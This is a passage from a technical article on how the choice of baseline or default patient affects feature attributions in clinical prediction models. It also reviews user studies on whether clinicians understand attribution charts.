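The base-of-tongue column goes from 1 to 0 and gets an attribution of $-0.80$, and the tonsil column goes from 0 to 1 and gets $+0.72$. Neither number means anything to an oncologist, but their sum, $-0.08$, is the difference between the two rates. A chart with a separate bar for each column would show two large bars for a difference of only 8 percentage points.

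The split between the columns is also arbitrary. The model $f = 0.50 + 0.30\,b + 0.22\,s$ gives every real patient the same output as the earlier model, because exactly one of the two columns is 1. Its columns get attributions of $-0.30$ and $+0.22$, which again sum to $-0.08$. Developers therefore need to add up the columns' attributions before they show a bar for tumour site, as Koenen and Wright (2024) do in their experiments in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. The chart in DITTO's first case study shows race as one feature, which suggests that its software adds up the race columns.

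Adding up the columns doesn't always repair the damage. Suppose the network has also learned a term $0.3\,b\,s\,t$, where $t$ is the T category minus 1. For every real patient either $b$ or $s$ is zero, so the term never affects a prediction, and testing the model on more patients wouldn't reveal it. On the line from a T1 tumour at the base of the tongue to a T3 tumour in the tonsil, however, all three factors are positive. The attribution to the T category changes by

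$$2\int_0^1 0.3\,(1 - \alpha)\,\alpha\, d\alpha = 0.1$$

and the summed attribution to the site changes by $-0.1$. The chart still starts and ends at the right values. But part of the tumour's bar now comes from the network's behaviour towards patients with two half-tumours. Captum's standard settings evaluate the gradient at 50 points between the baseline and the patient and at neither end, so all 50 are fractional whenever the tumour site differs.

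Numbering the sites would make this worse. If the base of the tongue is 0, the soft palate 1 and the tonsil 2, the patient halfway between the base of the tongue and the tonsil has a tumour of the soft palate, so what the network has learned about soft palate tumours affects the explanation for a tonsil tumour.

Baseline Shapley values avoid the half-and-half patient by switching the site from one value to the other in a single step. Every hybrid therefore has exactly one tumour site, and the hidden term $0.3\,b\,s\,t$ is always zero. AWS describes Clarify's calculation this way, with each feature at either the baseline's value or the patient's. The developer has to treat the site as one feature, because switching its two columns separately creates one patient with no tumour site and another with two.

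### Diagnosis codes

Many clinical models read a patient's history as a sequence of diagnosis codes, of which there may be thousands. Each code has an index number that serves only as a label, so a straight line between two index numbers has no clinical meaning. In an example from PyHealth, a library for models of health records, type 2 diabetes has index 245 and the baseline has index 0, which marks an empty place in the record. A quarter of the way from the baseline to the diabetes code, the index is 61.25. The program fails because no code has that index.

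The solution is to interpolate one step later. The network begins by converting each code into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 numbers that it has learned to associate with that code. A straight line between two embeddings gives the network numbers that it can process. If $e$ is the embedding of the patient's code and $e'$ is the baseline's, the attribution to the code is

$$\sum_k (e_k - e'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_k}\, d\alpha$$

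where $k$ runs over the numbers in the list. Summing over $k$ does the same job as summing the one-hot columns, since a single number in an embedding means nothing to a clinician. The points between two embeddings still needn't represent any disease, so the calculation runs but can have the same trouble as the half-and-half tumour.

The developer also needs a baseline embedding. By default, PyHealth replaces every code with a marker for "unknown", which describes a patient with as many entries in the record as the real one, but with unknown diagnoses. Most of the effect of simply having a long record should then cancel out in the comparison. Using the marker for an empty position instead would describe a patient with no recorded history, and the effect of record length would be divided among the attributions for the diagnoses.

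PyHealth's default for continuous inputs is 0.01, although one of its examples calls it a "zero baseline". This value is almost exactly average if the developer has standardised the laboratory results. But if potassium enters the model in its usual units, a healthy value is about 4, and no living patient has a value of 0.01.

Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026), in *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, propose the average input embedding as the baseline. They compute it on a validation set to keep the points on the line close to typical records. They tested it on predictions of new heart failure in MIMIC-IV, an American hospital database, and of early death in a Swedish cohort. The average embedding improved both of their measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction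 when they remove the codes with the largest attributions, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when they keep only those codes, so lower is better.

Their abstract gives no figures for that improvement. It reports a 9–18% reduction in a measure of how widely the credit spreads, but this is for their second proposal, which spaces the points along the line by $\alpha(t) = t^\theta$ and picks $\theta$ for each patient to concentrate the credit on fewer codes. The faithfulness scores hardly changed. The second proposal is a little puzzling, because the exact integral depends only on the line, not how fast one moves along it. The gain must come from the approximation or from weighting the points differently, and in the second case the attributions may no longer satisfy completeness.

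The average embedding is more like the inputs the network was trained on than a row of unknown codes is, and the results suggest that this helps. But a clinician can't picture it, because it averages the numbers for many codes and corresponds to no diagnosis. If a chart started from it, we couldn't describe the starting point in words.

### Values that don't occur together

A default patient can be impossible even if every variable is coded correctly and has a common value. Suppose that 40% of a clinic's patients are men with prostate cancer, 30% are women with breast cancer and 30% are women with ovarian cancer. The most common cancer is prostate cancer and the most common sex is female, so a default patient built from the most common values is a woman with prostate cancer.

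Training hardly constrains the model's output for an impossible default patient. Two networks could agree on every real patient but give this default patient outputs of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose both give a woman with breast cancer 0.6. She has the default sex, so the method attributes the whole difference from the default output to her type of cancer. That attribution is $+0.4$ with the first network and $-0.2$ with the second. No test on real patients could show which explanation is better, because the networks differ only on a patient who can't exist.

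Most implausible defaults are less absurd and harder to spot. If a model uses 20 independent yes-or-no variables, and 70% of patients have the more common value of each, then only $0.7^{20}$, or 0.08%, of patients have the more common value on all 20. In a cohort the size of DITTO's, the expected number of such patients is less than 0.5.

DITTO's default patient is a white man with a T1 N0 tumour at the base of the tongue. If these features were unrelated, the cohort would be expected to include about 1.7 such patients, based on how common each feature is. The real number may be lower, because many of the 20 patients with clear nodes probably had large tumours. Replacing T1 N0 with T2 N2 would raise the expected number to about 41. Adding the lowest pathological grade to T1 N0 would make a match very unlikely, since only six patients had grade 1 tumours. A typical default patient is therefore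 clearly more likely to match a real patient than one with the least disease, though this advantage shrinks as the number of variables grows.

The hybrids in a Shapley calculation can be impossible even when both the default and the real patient are ordinary. DITTO's inputs include the AJCC stage and the T and N categories, which largely determine it. Switching one feature at a time from a T1 N0 stage I default to a patient with T4 N3 disease produces a hybrid with T4 N3 and stage I. Integrated gradients handles this case better because all three variables rise together along the line, although it creates fractional patients, which Shapley values avoid. A developer can avoid many of the contradictions by switching the staging variables as a group, but they then share a single bar.

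In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out that the straight line integrated gradients follows from the default patient to the actual patient can pass through regions where the gradients are noisy. An earlier method bends the path to avoid large gradients, but they find that its intermediate inputs still stray from the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie. They propose a path that follows the manifold more closely. Changing the path can't correct a default patient that is off the manifold, because every path starts there.

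DITTO already has a tool that could test its default patient. For each patient, the tool measures how far the network's internal representation lies from those of the rest of the cohort, and shows a thumbs-up if the distance is below the 75th percentile or a thumbs-down if it is above. Wentzel and colleagues added this because a clinician wanted to know when to trust a recommendation. The developers could run the default patient through the same check. A thumbs-down would mean that every waterfall chart in the system starts from the kind of prediction the tool is meant to warn clinicians about.

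If the default patient fails the plausibility check, the simplest repair is to replace it with the most similar real patient in the training data. That patient's values have occurred together at least once, although one record is weak support. Baselines built from the data of the patient being explained need a similar check, which is why Geiger and colleagues require theirs to look plausible.

### A simulation with known effects

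With real patients, it is hard to tell whether an unfamiliar baseline distorts the attributions, because nobody knows the correct ones. Koenen and Wright (2024) avoided this problem by simulating the data. They wanted to explain why popular attribution methods often rank features differently for the same prediction, which is known as the disagreement problem.

They generated outcomes from a formula of the form

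$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_{12}\, g(X_{12}) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $g$ is a straight line, a line with bends or a function with jumps. In other runs all 12 features were categorical, with 4 or 12 levels each. They trained neural networks on the data, repeated each setting 200 times, and measured the correlation between a feature's attributions and its true effects, $\beta_j\, g(x_j)$, over 1,000 test cases. They compared unscaled inputs, standardised inputs and inputs divided by their largest absolute value. For categories they compared numbering, one-hot coding, one-hot coding with a column dropped, and binary numbers spread over several columns.

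With standardised inputs and one-hot coding, most methods produced attributions that correlated closely with the true effects. With a zero baseline and either of the other two scalings, the correlations fell and became less stable as the effects grew more complicated. Numbering the categories instead of one-hot coding them caused the same problem. Using the average of each feature as the baseline largely fixed this, and integrated gradients then did about as well as methods that average over many baselines. Methods with a built-in zero baseline, such as multiplying the gradient by the input, can't use the average instead, and they performed poorly on the non-linear effects. Koenen and Wright concluded that different baselines were the main cause of the disagreement between methods.

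The score was a correlation with the exact attribution, which in a formula without interactions is $\beta_j\,[g(x_j) - g(x'_j)]$. Changing the baseline shifts this attribution by the same constant for every patient, which doesn't affect the correlation. A network that had learned the formula perfectly would therefore have scored 1 with any baseline. The zero baseline must have done worse because the networks were imperfect, probably most of all away from the bulk of the data. This supports choosing a baseline where the model is accurate. It doesn't help decide whether a clinician should compare a patient with the average patient or with one who has the least disease, because that choice only shifts the exact attributions by a constant.

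The comparison of codings is harder to interpret because the coding also changed how well the networks predicted. With 12 levels, the networks explained 48% of the variation with one-hot coding but only 37% with numbered categories. The simulated effects also rose in equal steps from the first level to the last. If Koenen and Wright numbered the levels in that order, the simulation favoured numbering, which could do worse on tumour sites numbered in an arbitrary order.

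In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and the test was whether each method gave those ten the largest attributions. Using a single baseline worked markedly worse than averaging over many, even when that baseline was the mean. One likely reason is that an important feature gets almost no attribution whenever its value is close to the mean.

Koenen and Wright drew every feature independently and included no interactions. With independent, bell-shaped features, the average case lies where the data are densest, so the mean baseline had an advantage it may not have with hospital data. A simulation in which some values never occur together, such as the clinic's most common sex and most common cancer, would be a harder test.

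## What clinicians understand of the reference patient

Clinicians can misread a chart even when the default patient it starts from is plausible and correctly coded. Each of the two main rules for choosing that patient could make the chart easier to read. Using the lowest values means that a longer bar usually indicates more disease, while using the most common values gives a default that resembles many patients the oncologist has met. Researchers need to watch clinicians read the charts to find out which advantage matters more.

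Such a study could measure whether oncologists call a chart clear or useful, whether they understand it, and whether it helps them make fewer mistakes about who should have chemotherapy. For example, the chart for the T3 N2 patient starts from T2 N2 and has no bar for lymph nodes. An oncologist understands the chart if she knows that the bar is missing because the default patient is also N2. If she wrongly concludes that the model ignores lymph nodes, she may still find the chart clear. Wentzel and colleagues cite research in which many users put too much trust in faulty explanations that they didn't properly understand.

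Besides the feedback on DITTO, three user studies are relevant. Brown and colleagues compared attributions with two other types of explanation, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley attributions. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues gave intensive-care clinicians treatment recommendations for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, some of which included a SHAP chart.

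| | Liking | Understanding | Decisions | Did participants know the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentzel and colleagues | Discussion and interviews | No test | No test | Unclear |
| Brown and colleagues | Ratings of trust, comments | Self-ratings | Changes in ranking, with no right answer | Unclear |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Ratings of usefulness | Remarks while thinking aloud | Agreement with the AI, with no right answer | Partly |
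| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | "Clear" or "confusing" | No test | Accuracy and time | Almost certainly not |

### What readers liked

Almost all the evidence on DITTO concerns whether people liked it. Wentzel and colleagues showed a version of the interface to 11 physicians from the head and neck cancer group at MD Anderson. Several knew the dataset, but none had helped to design the system. The physicians received an overview, a demonstration and a link to try DITTO themselves, then took part in an open discussion and a feedback interview. Wentzel and colleagues don't report whether anyone explained the default patient. They also ran two case studies with one clinician and one data-mining researcher, and a collaborator called the waterfall chart "very intuitive". None of these evaluations compared one default patient with another.

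Brown and colleagues worked with 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who didn't give a role, from two American health systems. Each participant assessed five synthetic patients whom the model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, they saw three explanations in random order. One was an attribution chart, with the median of 100 training records as the baseline. The second, a counterfactual, showed a few measurements that would have to change for the model to stop flagging the patient. The third, a rule, listed a few conditions that were enough to keep the patient flagged.

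Participants rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −2 to +2. For the statement that the explanation increased their trust in the model, attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. In the written comments, 15 of 24 remarks about attributions were positive, compared with 4 of 23 about counterfactuals. Clinicians evidently like attribution charts, at least those that start from a median patient.

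The sepsis study also found that clinicians like explanations. Each of its 24 participants treated four patients from a hospital database, with no AI for the first and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also had a SHAP chart, and for the fourth, a chart of alternative treatments. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the text alone (95% interval 0.24 to 1.43). Since the displays always came in this order, some of the gain may have come from practice with the system.

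Only Oliveira e Silva and colleagues varied the reference. Their participants reviewed 3,735 cases and called each explanation "clear" or "confusing". The odds of "clear" were 0.57 times those of the average explanation when attributions used an all-zero baseline, and 1.17 times when they used the mean, so the odds were roughly twice as high with the mean as with zeros. This is little evidence against a T1 N0 default, because all-zero baselines mostly describe patients who could not exist.

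A version that fills in each missing feature separately from the data had the highest odds, 1.52. This method readily creates people whose values don't belong together, but readers never see those people, so a high clarity rating is not evidence that the reference is plausible. A standard computer test, which removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, did not predict the ratings either. The all-zero baseline did best on this test, but readers found its explanations among the most confusing.

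### Signs of misunderstanding

Brown and colleagues asked clinicians whether they understood each explanation. Attributions averaged 0.88, counterfactuals 0.67 and rules 0.66. When participants rated the three types again at the end, the differences were no longer significant. Nobody tested their understanding, for example by asking what a bar of zero length meant. Before the first case, participants read how to interpret each type of explanation, but the article doesn't say whether the instructions mentioned the median record. A nurse who thought the chart compared her patient with a healthy person could honestly have agreed that she understood it.

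The charts in that study also had a second reference. The researchers standardised each patient's attributions before showing them, so a score of zero meant an average attribution for that patient. Suppose that a patient has only four features:

| | Attribution | Score on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0.4 | +1.26 |
| Second feature | 0.3 | +0.63 |
| Third feature | 0.1 | −0.63 |
| Fourth feature, same as the baseline | 0 | −1.26 |

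The third feature raised the risk but has a negative score. The fourth matches the baseline and should have no bar, but it has the most negative score. Standardised scores always sum to zero, so they don't satisfy completeness either. The distortion was probably small in the study, because the model used 55 features at many points in time and most of the attributions must have been close to zero. The distortion could easily change what a clinician concludes from a waterfall chart with ten bars.

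The sepsis study provides the best evidence of how clinicians read a chart, because participants said what they were thinking as they worked. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each group. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether a patient belonged to a group. The SHAP chart explained that model, so it explained the recommendation only indirectly. It listed the five variables that contributed most and showed how each of the patient's values differed from the average. Participants therefore saw a reference, but they could easily misunderstand what the chart explained.

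One clinician wondered why a low level of urea in the blood would lead the AI to recommend fluids rather than vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The clinician couldn't find a reason and decided against the recommendation. The clinician wanted to know why the AI favored one treatment over the other, but the chart compared the patient with the average patient, so changing the default patient would not have answered the question.

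Another participant had assumed that the recommendation depended on central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart. CVP wasn't among the chart's five variables, and the clinician remarked, "I don't think that CVP was considered". The clinician may have been right, but CVP could also have been missing because the patient's value was near the average or because it was the sixth most important variable. An oncologist could wrongly conclude that a model ignored lymph nodes when the default patient is N2. The two remarks show that such misunderstandings are possible, but not how often they happen.

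The audit of Shapley attributions didn't test whether participants understood the baseline, and they almost certainly didn't know what it was, because the experiment was blinded and the screen looked the same for all eight versions. Under the bars, the program printed reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high" without stating what 70 was compared with. Participants could also see how each of the patient's values compared with the whole dataset. This may have favored the mean baseline, because someone who doesn't know the reference will probably compare the patient with the dataset shown on the screen.

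### Whether decisions improved

In the audit, participants decided whether each case was a risk, and the researchers knew the correct answer. Neither the mean baseline nor the all-zero baseline had a reliable effect on accuracy, but the uncertainty is large. For the mean baseline, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.55, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Median review time was 16% longer with the all-zero baseline than with no explanation.

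Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, relying on a machine more than its performance justifies, because some explanations, including those from the mean, raised confidence without improving accuracy. The warning is reasonable, but accuracy didn't measurably fall either. The participants also differed from oncologists, who are more likely to know a great deal about tumours and nothing about Shapley values. Most participants were familiar with Shapley explanations but, for every dataset, most said they lacked knowledge of the subject.

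The sepsis study measured agreement with the AI, since nobody knows which treatment would have been best. Participants chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of cases when they saw its recommendation, with or without an explanation, and in 33% when they didn't see it. Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately picked cases in which the AI differed from what most clinicians had done, so a higher rate of agreement wouldn't necessarily have been an improvement.

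In Brown and colleagues' study, nurses and physicians ranked the five features they thought best indicated a patient's risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation. They changed the rank of 0.81 features on average after an attribution chart, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. The study had no correct ranking against which to judge these changes. But if clinicians adjust their views of a patient to fit the longest bars in a chart, whoever chooses the default patient influences those views. A T2 N2 default could lead an oncologist to rank an N2 patient's nodes lower than she would without the chart.

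### An experiment on comprehension

None of these four studies gave people charts with different default patients and tested whether they read them correctly. The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could show some oncologists a chart that starts from T1 N0 and others a chart for the same patient that starts from T2 N2. Half of each group would also get a caption that describes the default patient. Everyone would then answer questions such as these:

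- Would the score change if this patient's nodes were clear?
- Does this patient have more spread to the nodes than most patients here?
- What would the comparison patient score?

The researchers could compute the right answers from the model and the hospital's records. They should also ask for a treatment decision and include some cases where the model is wrong, because a reader who answers all three questions correctly may still follow a bad recommendation.

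Such a study would need more people than the existing ones, or several charts per person. Suppose 60% of readers would answer a question correctly with one default and 80% with the other. If each person answered once, the study would need about 82 readers for each default to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Brown and colleagues had 39 participants, which would be too few for this design.

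### Disclosing the default patient

Until someone runs that experiment, developers can at least print the comparison on the chart. Readers need to know the default patient's values, the model's output for that patient, and what the bars measure.

Listing every value for the default patient would crowd out the explanation, because DITTO has many inputs, including 14 regions of the neck. In Brown and colleagues' study, 30 of 39 clinicians also preferred a short display, with only the top few features of an attribution. The chart could describe the default patient in one line, such as "T1 N0, never smoked", and link to the full record.

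The question that a chart answers depends on the output as well as the default patient. In DITTO, the question should specify whether the chart explains the imitation version or the optimal one. An oncologist who confuses the two might mistake a habit of the hospital's physicians for a medical reason.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a developer's main duty to the reader is disclosure. They consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline, or claims that the result is canonical when another baseline would have changed it. Otherwise, they call it "the correct behaviour", because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The first three items cover the output being explained, the definition and display of the features, and the baseline. The rest cover the method,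 its approximations, and the tests and known weaknesses that are relevant to the result.

Using the checklist would have revealed several of the problems above. Standardising the attributions is a display choice that a study should report, and so is DITTO's practice of combining small bars into "other". DITTO would have trouble with the third item because its paper describes the default patient in conflicting ways. By Sarpong and Commey's standards, DITTO's dependence on the baseline is therefore a fault, though the developers could fix it with a few sentences.

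The argument holds for a research paper, whose readers can look up the baseline before they rely on a result. Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist, which they call a proposal and not an established standard, for authors and reviewers. One of their sample entries gives the baseline as the "empirical training distribution, 1000 reference samples". Another researcher could repeat the calculation from this description, but few oncologists would learn from it whom their patient is being compared with.

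### A reader who skips the label

A busy oncologist may look only at the bars and not read the label. If so, she will assume a default patient of her own, and the developer's disclosure won't affect her conclusion.

Suppose the T3 N2 patient's chart uses a T2 N2 reference patient, but the oncologist assumes the reference patient has very little disease. She sees no bar for the nodes and concludes that the model doesn't use them.

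Suppose instead that the chart starts from T1 N0 and the oncologist assumes it starts from the hospital's usual patient. She sees two bars of 0.4 and concludes that this patient's nodes are worse than usual and that the usual patient scores 0.2. Both conclusions are wrong, because the usual patient is also N2 and scores 0.7. She has a good chance of noticing the error, since she sees N2 patients every week. The earlier mistake is harder to catch because it is about the model, and nothing in her clinical experience contradicts it.

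That is a reason to prefer the lowest values as the default for a patient with advanced disease, but not for one with mild disease. A hurried reader who sees a T1 N0 patient's empty chart might conclude that the model had no basis for its prediction. So neither default is safe for every patient if the reader skips the label. The mistakes oncologists would make depend on which reference patient they assume. If people explain events by what was unusual, oncologists could assume either the hospital's usual patient or a healthier one.

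A reader can misread the chart even after studying the label that discloses its baseline. Suppose a biopsy shows that the T3 N2 patient's nodes are clear after all, and the hospital gives chemotherapy to patients who score above 0.5. Her chart starts from T1 N0 and has a node bar of 0.4, so the oncologist subtracts 0.4 from her score of 1.0 and expects 0.6, which is still above the threshold. The model would actually output 0.4, because the node bar contains only half of the interaction between tumour and nodes. Sarpong and Commey list a similar misreading among the errors in published studies, where researchers treat an attribution as the effect of changing a feature by one unit.

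Better design could help with all of these mistakes. The developer can put the comparison in the chart's title, where it is harder to miss than in a footnote. Stating the comparison worked in the experiment where nurses explained their choice of career, but there it was part of the question they had to answer. The developer can also keep a row for every important feature that matches the default and write "same as comparison patient" where the bar would be. The chart can also give the score the patient would have if one important finding were different.

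For the T3 N2 patient, a caption for the lowest-value default could read:

> This patient scores 1.0, while a patient with the least disease (T1 N0) scores 0.2. Her larger tumour accounts for 0.4 of the difference and the spread to her lymph nodes for the other 0.4. With the same tumour but clear nodes, she would score 0.4.

With the most common values as the default, it could read:

> This patient scores 1.0, while a patient with this hospital's most common stages (T2 N2) scores 0.7. Her larger tumour accounts for the whole difference. The model also uses her lymph nodes, but they have no bar because both patients are N2. If her nodes were clear and her tumour were the same, she would score 0.4.

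The last sentence is the same in both captions because it compares the patient with herself, not with the default patient. It is a small counterfactual explanation. Brown and colleagues' participants were not fond of counterfactuals on their own, but 18 of the 39 wanted more than one type of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals.

Both captions are more than 50 words, and an oncologist between appointments may read only the opening question, which gives the default patient's stages and score. A reader who stops there will miss the warning about the nodes later in the second caption, so the "same as comparison patient" row matters more for a chart that starts from the most common values.
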